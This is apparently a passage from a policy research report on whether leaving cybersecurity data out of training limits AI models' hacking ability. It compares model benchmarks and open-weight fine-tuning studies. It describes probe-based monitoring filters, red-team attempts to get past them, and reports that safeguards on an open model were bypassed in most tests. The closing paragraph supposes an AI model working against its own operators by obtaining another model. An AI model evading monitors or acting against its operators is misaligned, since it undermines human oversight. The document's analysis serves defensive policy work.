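On OSS-Fuzz, four more levels separate a crash from the top score. Opus 5 crashed about 659 targets and got the top score on 4 of them, or 0.61%. Mythos 5 crashed about 664 and got it on 13, or 1.96%. If every level were equally hard, their success rates per level would be

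Opus 5: 0.0061^(1/4) ≈ 0.28

Mythos 5: 0.0196^(1/4) ≈ 0.37

Real levels aren't equally hard, and many crashes can't be exploited at all. But the calculation shows how a moderate difference at each level can become a threefold difference at the end. Either a lack of exploit practice or a slightly weaker model could produce that difference.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* says that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. The announcement says only that the company avoided cyber tasks and that Opus 5 trails at exploitation; it doesn't claim that one caused the other.

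The best reason to think that excluding cyber tasks from training made Opus 5 weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits is that Opus 5 wasn't behind at ordinary programming. At maximum effort, it came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, and it beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a test of difficult software tasks. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so if exploit writing simply followed from programming ability, Opus 5 should have matched Mythos 5 at writing exploits too.

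That comparison is somewhat biased against Mythos 5, however. On Frontier-Bench, Opus 4.8 took over whenever a filter blocked Fable 5 or Opus 5, and Anthropic expects Opus 5's cyber filters to trigger about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Fable 5's scores may therefore understate what its weights can do.

Model size is the obvious alternative explanation. Anthropic doesn't give parameter counts for these models, but Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which suggests that it may be smaller. A smaller model could match a larger one on many coding tests but fall behind on the longest problems. ExploitGym, a public test of 869 known flaws in ordinary software, V8 and the Linux kernel, shows a similar pattern. The model is given the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and has to use the flaw to run its own code. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5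 when both had two hours but fell behind when both had six.

The decision to avoid training on cyber tasks may not explain why Opus 5 trails Mythos 5 at exploitation, because Opus 5 also seems to trail at long, difficult work in biology, where Anthropic reports no comparable decision. Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on automated biology and chemistry tests, and sometimes did slightly better, but Anthropic still considers Mythos 5 stronger at long, autonomous biological research.

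The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 could measure the value of practising on exploit tasks, but only if Mythos 5 had that practice. Otherwise something else must explain the gap, since Opus 5 didn't have it either. The cyber chapter of the Opus 5 card doesn't settle whether Mythos 5 practised on such tasks. Anthropic's insistence that Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 received no targeted cyber training might suggest that Mythos 5 did, but that is only an inference.

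The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, leans toward the view that Mythos Preview's generation of models gained attack skills without explicit training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute tested an OpenAI model that performed about as well as Mythos Preview. The institute saw this result as part of a trend in which attack skills increasingly emerge from better programming and autonomy. It was judging from the models' performance, though, and a developer could have trained a model on cyber tasks without an outside tester being able to tell.

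The spread among models without targeted cyber training also suggests that general ability is the main cause. On ExploitBench, Sonnet 5 wrote no complete exploits, Opus 4.8 wrote 2 and Opus 5 wrote 99. All three seem to have been trained under the same policy, yet the range of their results is far wider than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

Opus 5 may also have stopped short of some complete attacks because it was trained to refuse harmful requests. Turning off the filters doesn't undo that training, and a model that sometimes stopped before finishing an exploit would score well on crashes and badly on complete attacks. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as less willing to cooperate with misuse than any other model it had tested.

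Anthropic could separate these explanations by repeating the later stages of Opus 5's training with cyber tasks included and comparing the two versions. Moonshot made a similar comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the filtered version failed twice as many exploit tasks as the unfiltered one. That makes it plausible that excluding cyber tasks had some effect on Opus 5 too, but the companies removed different things and used different tests, so Moonshot's result can't show how much of Anthropic's gap comes from exclusion.

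### Letting users search source code

Anthropic monitors conversations with Opus 5 to keep it from helping attackers, rather than relying on what was left out of its training. A small detector, called a probe, checks the model's internal activity in every conversation. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a separate language model reviews it and decides whether to block it.

These filters have a much larger effect on what users can get from a model than any effect Anthropic has reported from excluding cyber tasks from training. Turning them on cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0%. In the Firefox test, neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 gained even partial control with the filters on.

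Anthropic lets every Opus 5 user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's filters had blocked. Opus 5's filters still block exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) and vulnerability searches of compiled programs, the form in which most commercial software reaches customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The change lets programmers check their code with the model before releasing it, so the filters hinder defenders less.

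The rule fits poorly with open-source software, because attackers can read the code as easily as its maintainers can. thezvi points out that the rule favours companies that publish only compiled programs. An attacker could use Opus 5 to find a flaw in an open-source library, then write the exploit by hand or with another model. Opus 5's weakness at exploitation would not prevent this, because the attacker would use it only to find the flaw, and it nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws.

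Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 extends the same permission to every Fable 5.1 user, even though it describes those models as the company's strongest yet at cyber tasks. Opus 5's weaker exploitation ability therefore doesn't seem to be why Anthropic allowed this use. The company seems to trust its filters to stop users from moving on to exploits, whether or not the model could write them.

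Testers had little success against those filters. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to Opus 5 for each task, told it what the filters had blocked, and let it go back and try something else. The tasks included building ransomware and exploiting real, publicly known flaws. The attacker's success rate was very low. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 100 hours on a set of example tasks and completed one.

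For someone who can only send prompts, then, exclusion is a second line of defence that matters when the filters fail.

### The models that followed

Mythos 5.1, released in September, was substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the Mythos 5.1 system card. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. The model that closed the gap also costs 40% less than Opus 5 for typical work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

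The implications for exclusion depend on whether Anthropic again avoided cyber tasks when training Opus 5.5. If it did, general progress made up for the missing practice within two months of Opus 5's release. If it didn't, lack of practice may have been what held Opus 5 back, but Opus 5.5 improved in so many other ways that the result would be weak evidence for this.

Anthropic tightened its filters as its cheaper models caught up. Anthropic's product page *Claude Opus 5.5* says the model was the first Opus to launch with cyber safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company did the same for Sonnet 5.5 less than a week later. Sonnet 5.5 had just scored higher than Anthropic's flagship on an agentic coding test.

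## Teaching security skills to open-weight models

Anthropic can tighten the filters on its models because it keeps the weights. A developer who publishes the weights cannot do this, so excluding data works only if the model still lacks the capability after other people train it further. Excluding only security material withholds little if specialised training adds little to a model that can already program. If that training adds a lot, exclusion withholds a lot, but an attacker who trains the model on the missing material gains just as much.

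Most experiments on this question add security training instead of removing it. They are an imperfect substitute for testing exclusion, because each model was already trained on whatever security text its pretraining data contained.

### Hacking practice for gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as good at hacking as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it a good deal further. gpt-oss is old and weak by the standards of late 2026.

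The researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. In a typical challenge, the contestant has to break a deliberately flawed program, website or cipher to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The model worked at a command line with security tools installed. It could also search the web, but the researchers blocked every site they found that contained solutions.

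The researchers kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them to test the model. They also tested it on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which an intruder had to move between several machines belonging to an online shop.

On the professional challenges, the extra training raised the score slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. On the simulated networks, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. These zero scores could hide a small improvement, so they show only that the trained model was still far from carrying out an intrusion alone.

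The researchers also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3 and, separately, had it propose several next steps and choose the best. No method added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of challenges the model solved within *k* attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

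Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. By the paper's fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. If α is 0.5, 367 attempts are equivalent to only about 19 independent ones, because the model keeps failing in the same ways. As with Codex, that many attempts would be practical on a copy of the software but probably not on a live system.

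The researchers gave several explanations for the small gain on the cyber tests. On biology, most of the improvement had come from removing refusals and from better web browsing. The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing did little because the trained model didn't try to search in 74% of cases, and searching turned up something useful in only 4%. This is mild evidence against the argument that a model can look up what it lacks, but the researchers had blocked the most useful pages.

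Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that practice on security tasks failed to fix these problems, because the model had already been trained extensively on general agentic work.

The study can't settle whether excluding only security text from training withholds much capability, because it had no version of gpt-oss trained without that text. Critics of this approach can argue that if an attacker with a million dollars to spend gains almost nothing by training a model on security practice, a developer who leaves that practice out withholds almost nothing. Supporters can reply that gpt-oss had probably been trained on plenty of security text already, and that a model without it might have done much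 worse to begin with. The study also used a small training set with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

### More post-training on a stronger model

A year later, further training had a much larger effect on a more capable open-weight model. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, built its August 2026 model, GLM-5.3, on the same pretrained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the new model's card on Hugging Face, every gain came from post-training, and scores on exploitation tests more than doubled. The company writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training.

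The gain was large in practice as well. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its security fixes before the fixes reach users. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Merely loading a malicious page could let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Because the model had to write a working exploit, the task measures attack ability and not just knowledge.

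The contrast between GLM-5.3 and gpt-oss supports the view that general weaknesses limited gpt-oss. It doesn't show how much security practice contributes, because the post-training that improved GLM-5.3's hacking also made it better at complex coding and long tasks. Z.ai calls the hacking ability emergent, but Moonshot saw a similar rise in Kimi K3.1 Pro and traced it to security data and tasks.

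GLM-5.3 shows a pattern similar to Claude Opus 5's in flaw finding and exploit writing. Baptista and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above the 83.8% Z.ai gave for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Exploit writing is therefore still the step that further training could improve most, and the one where excluding code from training data could withhold the most capability.

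The unchanged base model is the most worrying detail for exclusion during pretraining. Post-training alone more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploitation scores, whatever its pretraining lacked. An outsider with the GLM-5.2 weights could in principle have done the same, but only with Z.ai's skill, training tasks and computing power.

### Adding security knowledge

Training on security text mainly teaches a model facts rather than how to carry out attacks, which it learns through practice. Two research teams have trained small open-weight models on more security text, and their results indicate how much knowledge an attacker could restore this way.

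*RedSage*, whose web filter was mentioned earlier, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 12 billion more tokens, mainly from web pages about security, with some general text. It also trained the model on a much smaller collection of selected documents, including accounts of penetration tests, descriptions of attack techniques and manuals for command-line tools. Finally, it fine-tuned the model on general conversations and 266,000 security conversations that other language models had written from the selected documents.

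In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) used about a tenth as much data. They collected vulnerability records, catalogues of attack methods, rules for detecting intrusions and defensive guidance. They then had a language model rewrite each document in several forms, such as a textbook chapter, a set of questions and answers, or an explanation of why a flaw is serious. They trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on the result, then fine-tuned them on security and general conversations.

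| | RedSage | MiST, smaller | MiST, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Extra text before fine-tuning | about 12 billion tokens | about 1.2 billion tokens | about 1.2 billion tokens |
| Average score of the original Qwen3 model | 75.7% | 48.6% | 54.6% |
| Average score after security training | 81.3% | 61.7% | 63.2% |

The teams used different sets of tests, so the rows of scores are comparable only within each column.

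These are gains in knowledge and analysis. Most of the tests are multiple-choice questions or ask the model to classify a described vulnerability or attack. The RedSage developers didn't run interactive hacking challenges and left them out of their comparison of benchmarks. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively test tool use or long agentic work. Neither paper therefore shows whether its model got better at breaking into a computer.

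The gains are also uneven. Before the fine-tuning on conversations, continued pretraining raised RedSage's average on nine established tests by 3.75 points. Two of the tests account for four-fifths of that gain. One involves matching a vulnerability to the type of mistake that caused it, and the other is part of a set of questions about industrial control systems. On four of the other tests, the score changed by less than one point.

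A larger general model can do as well without the extra training. Qwen3-32B averaged 82.3% on the same established tests, a point more than the finished RedSage, which has a quarter as many parameters. On RedSage's own questions about offensive skills, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 86.2%, RedSage 89.1% and Qwen3-32B 89.0%. General pretraining had evidently taught these models most of what such questions measure. But as far as these papers describe it, Qwen3's pretraining was not filtered for security, so we can't tell from these scores how much a filtered model would know.

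One of MiST's tests, PrimeVul, is closer to real vulnerability research. The model is shown a flawed function and its repaired version, and must say whether each is vulnerable. A pair counts only if both answers are right, so random guessing would score about 25%. The security training raised the smaller model's score from 2% to 10%, but only from 13% to 15% when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. All these scores are below chance, presumably because the models tend to give the same answer for both versions. Although the smaller model had learned a great deal about vulnerabilities, it still couldn't reliably tell a flawed function from a repaired one.

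Security knowledge may still make later practice more effective. Ovadia and colleagues gave MiST and the original Qwen3 the same reinforcement learning on three security tasks, such as identifying the type of flaw in a piece of code. MiST was more accurate throughout the training, and it also gained more from fine-tuning on PrimeVul's own examples. An attacker restoring a filtered model would therefore benefit from training it on security text before having it practice tasks, and a developer who withheld that text would make the practice less effective. These results are the best evidence in either paper for security-only exclusion, though the tasks all involved analysis rather than attacks.

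The difficulty for exclusion is that the reading takes so little computing power. MiST's smaller model passed over its 1.2 billion tokens twice. By the rule of thumb used for the biology models, that takes

6 × 8 × 10^9 × 2.4 × 10^9 ≈ 115 × 10^18 operations

or about $380 at the speed and price assumed for the protein models. The same calculation gives about $1,900 for RedSage's extra reading. Neither figure includes the later fine-tuning or the work of preparing the data.

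Preparing the data has also become easier. Another open Qwen model rewrote MiST's documents. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. It always had the source document in its prompt, so it could work mainly by transforming text instead of recalling facts. A model with little security knowledge might do the same job, so filtering every open model wouldn't necessarily deprive attackers of this method. MiST also did better on nearly all the tests than a version trained on twice as much unprocessed security text. An attacker therefore needs only a modest collection of good public documents.

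### Using the same classifier to exclude security text

The classifier that found security pages for RedSage could also find them for removal. It flagged about 125 million documents in FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text. Those documents contain 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the total, so a developer could remove them all without running short of text.

It is harder to tell whether enough of the security text would be gone. If the flagged pages are all about security and make up 95% of the security text in FineWeb, the classifier missed about 4.7 billion tokens. That is nearly four times the size of MiST's whole training collection and about 30 times the 150 million tokens in RedSage's main set of selected documents.

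The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the missed pages would probably be lower in quality and scattered among other subjects. But quality matters a lot. RedSage's selected documents alone raised the average on the established tests by 3.64 points, while the security web pages alone raised it by 1.85 points, despite containing more than ten times as much text. A filter that removes nearly everything but misses a few excellent guides could leave most of the benefit in place.

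OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is another reason to doubt that partial removal works. The company filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it didn't. The two models differ in other respects, so this isn't a controlled test, but it suggests that removing half the text on a subject may achieve very little.

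Removing more text is difficult because it's unclear which text counts as security material. More than half the tokens in RedSage's main selected set came from manuals and quick guides for ordinary command-line tools, which any agent needs to use a computer. The paper doesn't measure each group of documents separately, so these may have been the least useful for the security tests. MiST's sources include documentation for operating systems, browsers and cloud services. A filter that removed all the text these teams found useful would also remove some of what a coding assistant needs to know.

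The classifier would also need retraining before it could serve as a safeguard. RedSage's developers wanted both defensive and offensive text, so their classifier didn't need to separate the two. They ran it on web pages, so anyone adapting it would have to check that it also works on source files, project histories and records of agents' work, where much of a modern model's programming skill comes from.

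Still, the classifier would make it fairly simple to test security-only exclusion directly. A team could pretrain one model on all of FineWeb and another on FineWeb without the flagged pages, with the same ordinary code and post-training for both. The test would have to measure whether the models can produce working attacks, because multiple-choice scores could fall sharply while the ability to exploit a flaw barely changed.

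### What other developers release

An attacker can download another company's model instead of restoring the missing skills to a filtered one, so the effect of one developer removing code from its training data depends on how good other open-weight models are at hacking.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published Epoch AI's estimate in October 2026. It uses an index that combines the results of several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

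| Model | Weights | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | closed | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | closed | April | 165 |
| Opus 5.5 | closed | September | 171 |

GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in the comparison, scores between the closed models from March and April, six to seven months before the estimate. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

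The length of the lag depends on how it is measured. Between release dates, the gap was about four to six months, because GLM-5.3 had already been out for over a month in October. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared release dates for its July estimate of four to seven months. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

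The larger gap on whole networks could mean that open models lack hacking skill, or that they are worse at keeping a long task going. AISI could not tell which explanation was right by looking at where a model got stuck. It also considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

Some estimates put open models closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December. The difference may not be real, so it is weak evidence that missing security training holds open models back in hacking. The estimates use different tests and dates, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the general lag higher, judging GLM-5.2 similar overall to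 a closed model released about six months before it.

Epoch's scores also allow a rough estimate of what one company's exclusion would achieve. Suppose a developer is about to release an open-weight model that would score 165, and filtering lowers its score to 158. Attackers would then use GLM-5.3, which scores 160, so filtering would lower the best score available to them by five points rather than seven. Closed models gained 14 points between March and September, so five points is about two months of progress at that pace. If the unfiltered model would have scored only 159, filtering would make no difference to an attacker who picks the best model available.

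So exclusion matters most at the company whose open-weight model is furthest ahead. AISI points out that defenders can use the best closed models to prepare during the delay. Without filtering, Z.ai created a much shorter delay by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

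Simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI similarly found that refusals barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. Cyberattacks with these models are also cheap. A long attack on AISI's practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

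An agreement to withhold security training among all the companies that release leading open-weight models would achieve more than one company acting alone. Attackers would then have to add the training themselves to keep up with newer models. But nobody can recall published weights, so even if every company complied, attackers would still have GLM-5.3 and whatever they could train it to do.

Other companies' releases matter less when the concern is a model working against its own operators. To use GLM-5.3, such a model would need access to a copy and the hardware to run it, or to a company that offers GLM-5.3 online. Operators who control the model's network access could prevent that, and withholding security knowledge from it might still help them do so.
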